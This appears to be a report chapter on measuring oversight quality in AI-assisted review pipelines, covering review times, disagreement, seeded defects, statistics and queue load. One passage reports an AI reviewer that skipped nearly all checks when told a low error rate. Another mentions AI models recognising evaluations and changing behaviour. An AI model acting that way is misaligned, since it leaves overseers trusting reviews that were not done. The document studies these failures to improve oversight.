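### Why a change in either direction is a warning

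Skill, better tools and harder cases all change κ. The table applies the same formula to several situations that a manager might face.

| One week in the invented pipeline | Minutes per item | κ, in minutes | Reviewer detection | Review hours | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 4.3 | 90% | 100 | 38 |
| Reviewers skim | 7 | 4.3 | 80% | 70 | 56 |
| Better tools or more skill | 7 | 3.0 | 90% | 70 | 38 |
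| Harder cases, longer reviews | 13.8 | 6.0 | 90% | 138 | 38 |
| Harder cases, same review time | 10 | 6.0 | 81% | 100 | 54 |

Skimming and better tools both produce seven-minute reviews, but with very different results. When cases get harder, reviewers who maintain their standard need 138 hours, but only 125 are available. If they instead keep to 10 minutes per review, the effort measure stays flat while escaped defects rise by about 40%.

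Splitting the times by item type helps separate these explanations. If reviews of one type take longer and reviewers also disagree more often about that type, its rules are probably unclear. If times rise across many types just after a new model version arrives, the model may be making mistakes that are harder to spot. Reviewers may also speed up because the queue is full, so a fall in review time is more reassuring when they still open the same evidence as before.

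*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes several signs that reviewers are approving work without reading it. Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or they take no longer when the work is more complex. Reviewers overrule the AI less often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are suggestive at best, since a better AI system would also give reviewers less to overrule. To find out whether fast reviews are still good, a manager has to plant known defects among the items.

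### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

Lijo tested the effect of over-trust on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked short financial briefs drafted by another model, each with nine figures about three companies. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each error that reached the client as ten hours, so checking was well worth the time unless errors were rare.

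Of the 40 draft briefs, 12 (30%) contained a planted wrong figure. When Lijo gave the reviewer model the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When he told it that the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and none at all in 29 of the 40. Wrong figures got through in nine briefs (22.5%). The reviewer was no less strict with the evidence it did look up, and it corrected the brief whenever a line exposed the wrong figure. Telling it to treat the drafter's track record as unverified hardly helped, as 17.5% of briefs still went out with an error. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the model called the 3% rate unverified and then checked nothing.

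The experiment tested one AI model rather than people, and the model responded to costs written into its instructions. The result applies most directly to pipelines that use an AI model as a reviewer, where an outdated error rate in the instructions could lead the model to skip most of its checks. Lijo cites a parallel experiment with people, in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI got it right 84.5% of the time and took 38 minutes. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting got it right 60% of the time and took 26 minutes. The experiment did not establish that over-trust caused these differences.

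### What human reviewers do with their time

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, each participant used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of these, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants resolved 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they succeeded and 5.8 minutes when they failed. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

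The difference in time seems to support Lijo's model, but people who found a defect also had to repair the code and test it again, so finding the defect must have caused some of the extra time. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran a study without this complication, in which 12 employees of a technology company only had to judge whether an agent's answers to research questions were right. With the standard display, participants took 271 seconds on average when they correctly rejected a wrong answer and 252 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. With a new display, the times were 230 and 234 seconds. Good and bad decisions therefore took similar amounts of time, although the sample was small and a soft limit of five minutes probably compressed the differences.

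The new display listed each task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made, with links to the relevant steps. It helped people find errors faster, but overall accuracy barely changed (77% against 73%). When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. A company that judged such a tool only by review time and a staff survey would have considered it a clear success.

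What people checked seems more informative than how long they took. In the coding experiment, participants ran their own checks on 65 of the 71 tasks with hidden defects, but they produced evidence that exposed the defect on only 35, and five times they failed to recognise it. After they saw their results from the first three tasks, they resolved 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but they aimed the checks better and understood the results better. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

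Interviews suggest how skilled people come to approve work they have not fully read. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) spoke to 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them from the authors' own company. Many treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries for anything odd, and some trusted the agent most when the work was least familiar to them, such as in a programming language they did not know well. The authors regard these shortcuts as necessary because there is more output than anyone can read, but a plausible plan can mislead reviewers. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who saw the agent's process as a flowchart recognised 39% of wrong answers, compared with 65% for those who saw a checklist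 of requirements, though the two groups of tasks were different.

In the same interviews, developers gave reasons for rising effort. They found code harder to review when they had not written it, and each time the agent fixed one problem they felt obliged to reread everything in case it had changed something else. One developer still read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Developers said they checked prototypes less, so a lower median may mean only that the team is handling more prototypes.

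### Double reading and disagreement

In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and an arbitration panel settles disagreements. Some centres also send cases to arbitration when both readers want to recall the woman for further tests. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with an AI system on past images from 45,602 women and asked 22 readers to arbitrate the resulting cases. The arbitration rate rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at a centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and from 11.3% to 13.8% at one that arbitrated every recall. Overall accuracy was about the same as with two human readers.

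Another NHS study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, estimated that an AI second reader would cut ordinary readings by 46% and raise arbitrations by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. If one arbitration counts as five ordinary readings, total work falls by 32%, but the average effort per reading rises by about a fifth because the quicker, ordinary readings make up less of the work. The average time per opinion in a review pipeline can also rise while the total workload falls.

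A quick decision can still be a careful one. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which an AI system sent 1,345 mammograms to senior readers for an extra look. About 90% of these looks took no longer than an ordinary reading, which averages 59 seconds. The readers recalled 55 women, of whom 11 (20%) had cancer, close to the centre's usual 21.9%. This proportion does not show whether there were cancers among the cases they dismissed.

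Radiologists can be more suspicious of a machine than of a colleague, even though people who work with AI systems are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review first opinions from either an AI system or another radiologist, for a total of 1,760 readings. First and second readers agreed 93% of the time when both were human and 80% when the first was the AI. The odds that the second reader would correct a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Telling readers whether the first opinion came from a person or the AI raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. Most of the additional corrections were of false alarms, which this AI system produced often.

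Such suspicion can lead arbitrators to miss cancers. In the study by Warren and colleagues, arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had flagged a woman who had cancer or whose cancer was found later. However, in 36 of the 84 cases with a known tumour location, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators had some reason to reject the flag.

Normal disagreement varies so much that a review pipeline needs a separate baseline for each type of item, and for human–human and human–AI pairs. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye images, pairs of human readers disagreed on 5.7% to 10.3% of images when looking for macular degeneration, but on at most 0.3% when looking for blocked retinal veins. For blocked veins, the AI and a human reader disagreed on 7.3%.

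Low disagreement can also be misleading, because two reviewers who approve everything never disagree. About 30% of the items in the invented pipeline's queue are defective. Two independent reviewers who each catch 90% of defects and never reject a sound item will disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the defective items, or 5.4% of the queue. If both catch only 80%, disagreement rises to 9.6% of the queue. Double-checking 30 items a week would take five hours and turn up between one and two disagreements a week at first, so a manager would need about two months to be fairly sure of that increase.

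### Does overseeing AI wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that careless review is a predictable result of the job. They start from one of the "ironies of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, which is that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is to step in when it fails. AI agents add approval fatigue, because people who must approve one step after another stop paying attention to what they approve. In their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". They also fear that if developers train an agent on its users' approvals, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next version will be harder to review properly.

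Some evidence supports parts of this argument. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents let students finish tasks without understanding the code, but the study took only about two hours, and its warning about lasting damage to skills is a conjecture. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This may mean that attention fades quickly, but the second group had only six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

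Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to overseeing agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the person must follow and authorise as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. They do not expect better explanations and displays to solve the problem, because people seldom read explanations closely and no display cures exhaustion. They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI.

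Evidence that reviewers' skills decline over the long term is still limited. In the coding experiment, people who often delegated work to AI agents were no worse at finding hidden defects than those who seldom did, although a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate difference. Less human effort does not always mean worse results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a Swedish randomised trial of 105,915 women in which AI support reduced the reading workload by 44% while detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. The trial did not test whether radiologists keep their skills after years of working this way. A manager who suspects such a decline should compare the same team's detection of similar planted defects over many months, since review times alone could fall for good reasons.

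### Timing individual reviewers

Recording how long each reviewer takes is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer can later use the data to judge performance. Reviewers can also game the measure. If they know that the software flags anything under five minutes, they can leave an item open while doing something else. If their bonus depends on items per hour, they can skip the source documents, and if a rule requires them to open those documents, they can click on them without reading them.

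More intrusive monitoring would probably not help much. Dissanayake and colleagues had participants wear eye-tracking glasses and a watch that recorded heart rate and breathing. Eye movements did not reliably distinguish tasks where people resolved a defect from tasks where they missed it, and the watch data did not distinguish them at all.

For early warning, team figures by item type are usually enough. If one reviewer in five began approving everything within a minute, the team's median might hardly change, but the share of very short reviews would rise by about 20 percentage points. The manager could then plant defects across the whole team's work without singling anyone out. Team figures give little anonymity in a small team, however, and four people could supply all 125 hours in the invented pipeline. Reviewers should know what the software records and who can see it, and their individual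 times should not affect pay or quotas. They can still see their own figures, which are most useful for comparison with their own past. In the coding experiment, participants who reported checking more thoroughly than usual generally had done so, but comparing different people's ratings revealed little about who had checked more.

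## Planting known defects to measure detection

Planted defects, or seeds, can show whether reviewers still find defects, which review times and disagreement rates cannot. The seeded-defect detection rate takes more work to collect than the other three measures, because someone has to build the seeds, hide them among real items and make sure none reaches a customer.

### From software testing to airport X-rays

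Harlan Mills of IBM proposed seeding for software in the early 1970s. Someone plants errors in a program, and testers who don't know where they are search it as usual. If the testers find 80% of the planted errors, they have presumably found about 80% of the natural ones too, which gives an estimate of how many there were:

total natural errors = natural errors found ÷ share of planted errors found

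In the hypothetical pipeline, reviewers reject 162 natural defects a week. If the pipeline catches 81% of planted defects, the weekly total of natural defects should be about 162 ÷ 0.81 = 200, so about 38 escape. A manager can make this estimate without waiting for complaints.

Cameron (2013) points out in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* that the calculation works only if the planted errors are representative of the natural ones. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested this on 17 Pascal programs that different people had written to do the same job. The experimenters made 408 versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each version ran before it failed. Some planted errors were extremely hard to find and others were easy, and the natural errors also varied widely. Planted errors can therefore be as hard to find as natural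 ones, but the person planting them cannot assume that they will be.

Airports run the largest seeding programme. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners who report it then see a message that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

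The researchers also had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images for realism. Of these images, 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These faults were much more common when the system projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray (65% of images) than when it projected the weapon into a bag (8%).

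Clinical laboratories analyse samples whose contents an outside body already knows. If staff know that a sample is a test, they can take more care than usual. A blind sample arrives under an invented patient's name and goes through the same steps as any other, so it also tests reception, labelling and reporting. Blind samples take more work to arrange because someone has to invent the patient and keep the false result out of real records.

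### Choosing and building the defects

The team starts by listing the defects that would do the most harm, including those that reviewers have missed before. The list should cover missing material as well as wrong material. A deleted contract clause can do as much harm as a false one, but people tend to think of faults as things someone has added.

The pipeline's own history is the best source of realistic seeds. The team can take a fault that a customer reported and build it into a new item with different names and figures. Where no such history exists, an AI model can write candidates, but a person needs to check them. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a hand check of 40 errors planted in scientific papers, in which 33 were judged to be real errors, five ambiguous and two not errors. If 5% of a pipeline's seeds are not defects, a perfect reviewer will score only 95%.

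Planted defects that aren't real defects can distort the results even more. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested how well 12 AI models review the code that describes computer chips. Six of the 120 supposedly faulty designs were actually sound and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the faults that the models appeared to miss.

A second check is whether the seeds look natural. For *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark of gaps in research plans, raters judged 50 real and 50 artificial examples without knowing which was which. They found 93% of the real gaps and 91% of the artificial ones plausible. In *BuggyMLE* (2026), which plants bugs in machine-learning code, an AI judge scored 364 bugs for realism on a five-point scale. The average was 3.4, but 21 bugs got the lowest score because they looked like deliberate sabotage. A team can run a blind comparison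 like *IdeaAMBIG*'s on a few dozen of its own seeds. A plausible seed can still be easier to find than a natural fault.

Planted defects also need to vary in difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with subtle, clear and blatant errors. The researchers spread 12 errors over three copies of each paper, because a single copy with all 12 would not have resembled a real paper, and left a fourth copy without planted errors.

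The mix of easy and hard planted defects should stay the same from month to month. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of easy defects and 75% of hard ones. With three easy defects for every hard one, the overall detection rate is 90%. If the person creating the defects later makes half of them hard, the rate drops to 85%, although the reviewers are as good as before. Airports can estimate each weapon image's difficulty from how often screeners miss it over a year, and a review team could keep the same record for each type of planted defect.

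### Where the seeds enter the pipeline

The insertion point determines which safeguard the seeds test. The table shows what would happen to 100 seeds in the invented pipeline if they were as easy to spot as its natural defects.

| Insertion point | Seeds planted | Flagged by the screen | Caught by reviewers | Detection rate | Stage tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the screen | 100 | 90 | 81 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | Whole pipeline |
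| In the reviewers' queue | 100 | Not tested | 90 | 90% | Reviewers alone |

Anyone who quotes a seeded detection rate should say where in the review process they planted the defects. Otherwise a company could appear to improve from 81% to 90% just by planting them after the screen instead of before it.

Seeds planted before the screen provide the most information if the team records what happens at each stage. Of the 19 seeds that got through, the screen missed ten and the reviewers missed nine. A manager who saw only the final count would not know which stage to repair.

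Seeds planted in the queue let the team test reviewers without waiting for the screen. Each seed needs a reason for the flag, because real items arrive with one and a seed without it would stand out. The seeds should also be defects that the screen would normally flag, since reviewers may do badly on kinds that rarely reach the queue and aren't normally their work.

### Blinding, recording and removal

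Reviewers should know that seeding takes place, but not which items are seeds or when they will arrive. File names, item numbers and arrival times can all give a seed away. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) tested whether the AI model that scored his results could tell true claims from false ones, but he gave the two groups different labels and alternated them. The model could have achieved a perfect score from the labels alone, so he discarded the test and built another with neutral labels and a random order.

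For each seed, the log should record whether the screen flagged it, which reviewer saw it, how long the review took, and the reviewer's decision and reason. A rejection should count as a catch only if the reviewer identified the planted fault. In Mahmud's experiment, one AI model, Llama 3.3 70B, rejected 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

The log also needs results for sound items, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted defect. Another model in the experiment, GPT-4.1, missed fewer than 2% of the faulty designs but also rejected 59% of the sound ones. To measure wrongful rejections, the team can include items it has already confirmed to be sound, or have a second person check a sample of rejections.

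Every seed must be removed before release. In the invented pipeline, the screen sends ten of every 100 seeds straight to release, so a team that relied on reviewers to remove seeds would deliver those ten to customers, along with the nine that reviewers had passed. The team should list every seed in a separate register, and the release system should hold any item on the list. Someone should account for every seed at the end of each day. If an AI agent acts before anyone reviews its work, holding the item is not enough, so the team should plant a recorded or simulated run that cannot affect a live system.

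The team also has to keep seeds out of the screen's training data. A screen trained on seeds may learn to recognise them, which would raise its seeded detection rate without improving its detection of natural defects.

### Why people miss rare defects

People tend to overlook things that they seldom find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, demonstrated this with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

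Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that many of these misses are slips, in which people see the target but press the usual button too quickly. When they let people correct their last answer, many of the misses disappeared. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) notes that allowing corrections does not work for more difficult searches, in which people seem to stop looking sooner or need more evidence before they report a target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 60 people and attributes most of the misses to lapses of attention.

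About 30% of the escalated items in the invented pipeline are defective, so rarity should not be much of a problem there. If the AI system improved and defects became ten times rarer, about 18 of the 447 items in the weekly queue, or 4%, would be defective. Reviewers might then catch a smaller share of them, and the formula for escaped defects would overstate the benefit of the better AI system. Rarity is already a problem in the random audit of unescalated items, where only about one item in 500 is defective, so the earlier estimate that auditors catch 90% of the defects they see is probably optimistic.

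Seeding can counteract the effect by making defects less rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that raised detection of rare targets was short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also produced more false alarms.

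Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that scattering planted targets through the task worked about as well as presenting them in a burst. In later experiments, students searched for two letters, and the researchers varied how often each appeared among the planted targets. When four in five planted targets showed one letter, detection of that letter's real appearances rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. In another version, one letter was never planted, and its detection did not improve. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the commonly planted letter.

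Finding a letter on a screen is much simpler than reviewing a contract or a computer program. But if reviewers behave similarly, a team that plants only wrong totals will train them to look for wrong totals. Its seeded detection rate will rise, but reviewers will be no better at catching missing signatures. The seeds should therefore cover all the important defect types, and the report should give a separate rate for each type that has enough seeds to calculate one.

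Chen and Howe found less benefit. They compared double reading with a scheme in which one person read each image and the researchers planted enough extra targets to raise their frequency from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about the planting. In the experiment with tumour-like shapes, participants found more real targets under this scheme but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling targets from non-targets. Only 14 people did the initial searching, and the scheme was compared with double reading rather than with a single unaided reader. The result is still a good reason to monitor how often reviewers reject sound items after seeding begins.

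The number of seeds also matters, because raising the share of defective items can change how well reviewers detect them. Adding 18 seeds a week to the 600 items in the invented queue would raise that share only from 30% to 32%, so it would measure the reviewers' performance without changing it much. Adding five seeds to the 100 items in the weekly random audit would raise the share there from 0.2% to about 5%. If the team later stopped seeding the audit, the auditors' detection rate might fall below the measured rate.

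### How many seeds are enough

One week's seeds are too few to judge reviewers by. If reviewers in the invented pipeline catch 90% of seeds on average and are given 18 a week, they will miss three or more in about one week out of four. Their detection rate for that week would be 83% or lower, even though their average hadn't changed.

To detect a fall from 90% to 80%, the manager first decides how many errors of judgement to accept. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rate is still 90%, and an 80% chance of noticing when it has dropped to 80%. The standard formula then gives

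seeds needed = (1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 69

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detecting the fall. At 18 seeds a week, collecting 69 takes about four weeks. The formula is slightly optimistic because the number of missed seeds is always a whole number. An alarm set at 12 or more misses out of 69 would go off by mistake about 4% of the time and detect the fall about 75% of the time.

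| Change to detect | Seeds needed | Time at 18 a week |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers fall from 90% to 85% | 253 | 14 weeks |
| Reviewers fall from 90% to 80% | 69 | 4 weeks |
| Reviewers fall from 90% to 70% | 20 | Just over a week |
| Whole pipeline falls from 81% to 72% | 130 | 7 weeks |

The last row describes the same decline in reviewers' detection rate as the second, but measured only at the end of the pipeline. Detecting it there takes almost twice as many seeds because the screen's misses add variation unrelated to the reviewers. If the team records which seeds the screen flagged, it can calculate the reviewers' rate from those alone. About 77 seeds planted before the screen would then be enough, since around 69 of them would reach the queue.

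These figures assume that the manager already knows the normal detection rate. If the manager instead compares two periods, both rates are uncertain, and detecting the same fall from 90% to 80% takes about 157 seeds in each period. The team should therefore establish a reliable baseline while the pipeline is working well. How low the rate may fall before someone has to act is a separate decision.

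Sometimes a manager wants evidence that misses are rare. Lijo uses a standard result for this. After *k* tests with no failures, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

If a reviewer catches all 59 planted defects, the 95% upper confidence bound on their miss rate is just under 5%. If they miss one, it takes 93 seeds to get the bound below 5%. This test is strict, since even a reviewer who misses only 2% of defects has just a 30% chance of catching all 59. A perfect score on ten seeds is weak evidence because, at the same confidence level, the miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

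### Repeats on the same cases

All these calculations assume that each seed provides independent evidence. If a team plants the same wrong total in three copies of an invoice, the three seeds are not independent, because a reviewer who notices one will probably notice the others.

Kwon planted defects in eight code files and had AI reviewers examine each file three times, which gave 24 results for each way of reviewing. A single pass found the defect in 14 of 24 results. When the reviewers made a second pass, without seeing each other's findings, the number rose to 22. A standard test that treated the 24 results as independent gave a *p*-value of 0.017, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 2% of the time.

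But the three attempts on a file usually had the same result. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and set-up across the study's four set-ups, reviewers found the defect every time or never. Kwon therefore repeated the analysis by file. Two passes did better on five files, worse on none and equally well on three. If the two methods were equally good, the chance that all five differences would favour the same method is 2 × (½)⁵, or 0.0625, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. Correcting for his four comparisons weakened the result further.

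A second pass may still help, but eight files were too few to show it, and running each file ten times instead of three would not have solved the problem. Kwon calculates that a new experiment would need between 12 and 25 files, depending on how consistent the benefit is. The repeats did show how erratic the reviewers were. Two first passes with identical stored prompts found the defect in 15 and 20 of the 24 results, a larger difference than the second pass made within either set-up.

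A rough correction for groups of similar seeds is to multiply the number needed by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of seeds in a group and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their results. With groups of three and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 2, so the invented team would need 138 seeds instead of 69, and its four-week test would take nearly eight weeks. Seeds reviewed by the same person can also be similar, so the team should spread them across reviewers as well as item types.

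### One hundred errors in psychology papers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, listed 62 kinds of error in experimental psychology and, working with an AI model, planted 100 errors in ten published papers. The first set was so easy that the AI systems found practically everything, and it took several rounds to produce errors that distinguished good reviewers from bad ones. A set that easy would also be useless for monitoring, because the detection rate could stay near 100% while reviewers got worse at finding subtle errors.

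On the final set of 100 errors, the best of 11 AI systems, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same general-purpose model three times found no further errors, so combining different systems helped much more than repeating one. If all the errors had been equally hard and the systems had missed them independently, the systems together would almost certainly have caught all 100.

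All seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and about whether the authors had reported all their measures. A careful reader would ask why these were missing, but none of the systems flagged their absence. An operator who knew only that two AI reviewers agreed could not have detected this shared weakness.

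Litvak only spot-checked the planted errors and the scoring, and he did not measure false positives. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody knows how many were right. The study also does not establish how closely the planted errors resemble those that psychologists actually make.

### Are planted defects easier to find?

Mahmud's experiment provides the best evidence that planted defects are easier to catch than natural ones. It used 42 chip designs, each with a natural bug that an AI model had made while writing the code and an artificial one that software had inserted by changing a single element. Twelve AI reviewers missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 attempts (5.6%) and the artificial one in 9 of 504 (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a swapped symbol stands out, whereas a natural bug sits in code that was generated to look right. Kwon's warning applies here too, because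 the 504 attempts involve only 42 designs and a few hard ones could account for much of the gap. However, ten of the 12 models missed the natural bugs more often than the artificial ones.

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, report a far larger gap. They gave five AI models 100 code changes with planted bugs and 50 real changes from well-known software projects. They scored the models by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of bugs found with the share of warnings that were correct. The best model scored 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones.

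Much of this difference probably comes from the size of the changes. The planted bugs were in changes with a median length of five lines, while the real changes had a median of 117. The answer key for the real changes was also generated automatically from the lines programmers altered when they fixed the bug. Some of those alterations were unrelated tidying, so a model could lose points for not reporting a bug that wasn't there. The study therefore supports the conclusion that results on short, simple seeds are a poor guide to results on long, messy work better than it supports the claim that planting a bug makes it thirteen times easier to find.

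If seeds are easier to catch than natural defects, Mills's calculation can badly underestimate how many defects escape. Suppose the invented pipeline catches 81% of its seeds but only 60% of its natural defects. The 162 natural defects that reviewers reject each week are then 60% of a total of 270, so 108 escape, rather than the 38 calculated from the seeds.

Even if reviewers catch seeded defects more often than natural ones, the seeded rate can still be a useful warning, as long as it falls when detection of natural defects falls. The seeds need to be hard enough that tired or hurried reviewers miss more of them. It is safest to treat the seeded rate as an optimistic estimate of how well the pipeline works, and to use it mainly to track changes over time.

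A second, independent review gives some idea of how much the detection rate on planted defects overstates detection of natural ones. If the second reviewer finds 30 natural defects in a sample of the queue and the first reviewer had found 24 of them, the first reviewer's detection rate is about 80%. If the same person caught 90% of the planted defects, that would suggest the planted defects are too easy. Even the 80% may be too high, since both reviewers are likely to miss the hardest defects.

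### Suspicion, cost and unknown defects

Reviewers who suspect a test may work more carefully than usual. Riz à Porta and colleagues also worry that airport screeners might look for signs of a fake image instead of weapons. Pistillo and colleagues note that AI models increasingly recognise evaluations and change their behaviour, which raises a similar concern about AI reviewers. Steady seeding reduces the problem for people, because a reviewer who knows that any item might be a seed has no reason to be more careful at one time than another. The team can also compare review times, because reviewers who regularly spend longer on seeds than on similar real items have probably learned to spot them.

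Telling reviewers about the seeds they missed is fairer and more useful than keeping the whole programme secret, which they would have good reason to resent if they found out. In experiments by Becker and colleagues, planted targets improved detection of the more common letter even without feedback, but the researchers still recommend feedback, especially after a miss. Reviewers will recognise a seed they have been told about if they see it again, so the team needs a steady supply of new ones.

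Preparing the seeds is likely to take more time than reviewing them. In the invented pipeline, reviewers spend three hours a week on 18 seeds, which raises queue utilisation from 80% to about 82%. If building and checking each seed takes half an hour, the team spends another nine hours a week on preparation. An organisation short of time could plant fewer seeds and wait longer for a result, or concentrate on the defects that would do the most damage.

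A team can't seed defects of a kind that nobody has thought of. In the earlier example, the seeded rate would have stayed at 81% when the 200 defects of a new kind appeared, because the pipeline still caught the old kinds just as well. The team could have added the new kind to its seeds only after a random audit or a complaint revealed it.

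## How full the review queue is (queue utilisation)

Reviewers who are good at finding defects still need enough time to look for them. Queue utilisation shows whether they have enough:

utilisation = items arriving × average handling time ÷ reviewer time available

In the invented pipeline, this is 600 × 10 minutes ÷ 125 hours, or 80%.

The top of this fraction should count all the work that arrives, including work reviewers don't finish. A team can't work more hours than it has, so a measure based on finished work couldn't exceed 100%, however fast the backlog grew. The bottom should leave out time spent on meetings, training and holidays. If the invented team has four people on 40-hour weeks, dividing by their 160 paid hours would give 63%, which looks comfortable.

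### From 80% to 97%

If escalations rise by a tenth, to 660 a week, and harder cases make each review a tenth longer, at 11 minutes, the weekly work rises to 121 hours and utilisation to 97%. That leaves 4 spare hours instead of 25, although either change alone could pass for ordinary variation.

The effect on waiting is much larger. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, named after the two mathematicians who derived it around 1930, gives the average time an item waits before anyone starts on it:

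average wait = (ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)) × ((1 + c²) ÷ 2) × S

Here ρ (rho) is utilisation, and ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) is the congestion factor, which grows without limit as utilisation approaches 100%. c² measures how much handling times vary. It is their variance divided by the square of their mean, so it is zero if every item takes equally long. The table uses c² = 1. S is the average time one item occupies the team. If the invented team works a 40-hour week, it supplies just over three hours of review in every hour, so a 10-minute item occupies it for 3.2 minutes.

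| Invented pipeline | Starting point | After both increases |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated items a week | 600 | 660 |
| Minutes per item | 10 | 11 |
| Hours of work arriving | 100 | 121 |
| Utilisation | 80% | 97% |
| Congestion factor | 4 | 30 |
| Average wait, in working time | 13 minutes | 1 hour 46 minutes |
| Items waiting, on average | 3 | 29 |

The 21% rise in work makes the wait eight times as long because items arrive unevenly. A team with 25 spare hours soon catches up after a busy spell, but a team with four hardly can. Under the same assumptions, the busier team would receive more than 125 hours of work in over a quarter of weeks, compared with almost never before the rise.

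More variation in handling time lengthens the average wait, even if the average handling time stays the same. If every item took exactly 10 minutes, the average wait at 80% utilisation would be about 6 minutes. If nine items in ten took 5 minutes and the tenth took 55, the average handling time would still be 10 minutes, but the average wait would be about 21 minutes.

The formula assumes that items arrive at random and independently of one another, that the team works like one very fast reviewer, and that the queue has had time to settle, which would take several weeks at 97% utilisation. If items arrive in bursts, for instance because the screen runs overnight, waits are longer. John Kingman's widely used approximation then replaces the 1 in the second bracket with a measure of how irregular the arrivals are. The formula also assumes that reviewers work at the same pace whether the queue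 is short or long, but people often don't.

Utilisation tends to give earlier warning than the average wait. At 90%, the invented team has already lost half of its spare time, but the average wait is still only about half an hour, and few people would complain. Utilisation can also stay flat because reviewers are rushing. If they cut each review of the 660 harder items to 9 minutes, they would have 99 hours of work and utilisation would be 79%, but by the earlier checking model they would miss more defects. A manager can guard against this by also calculating utilisation from the time a careful review takes, measured on a sample of items that reviewers examine without time pressure.

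### A queueing model of AI-assisted work

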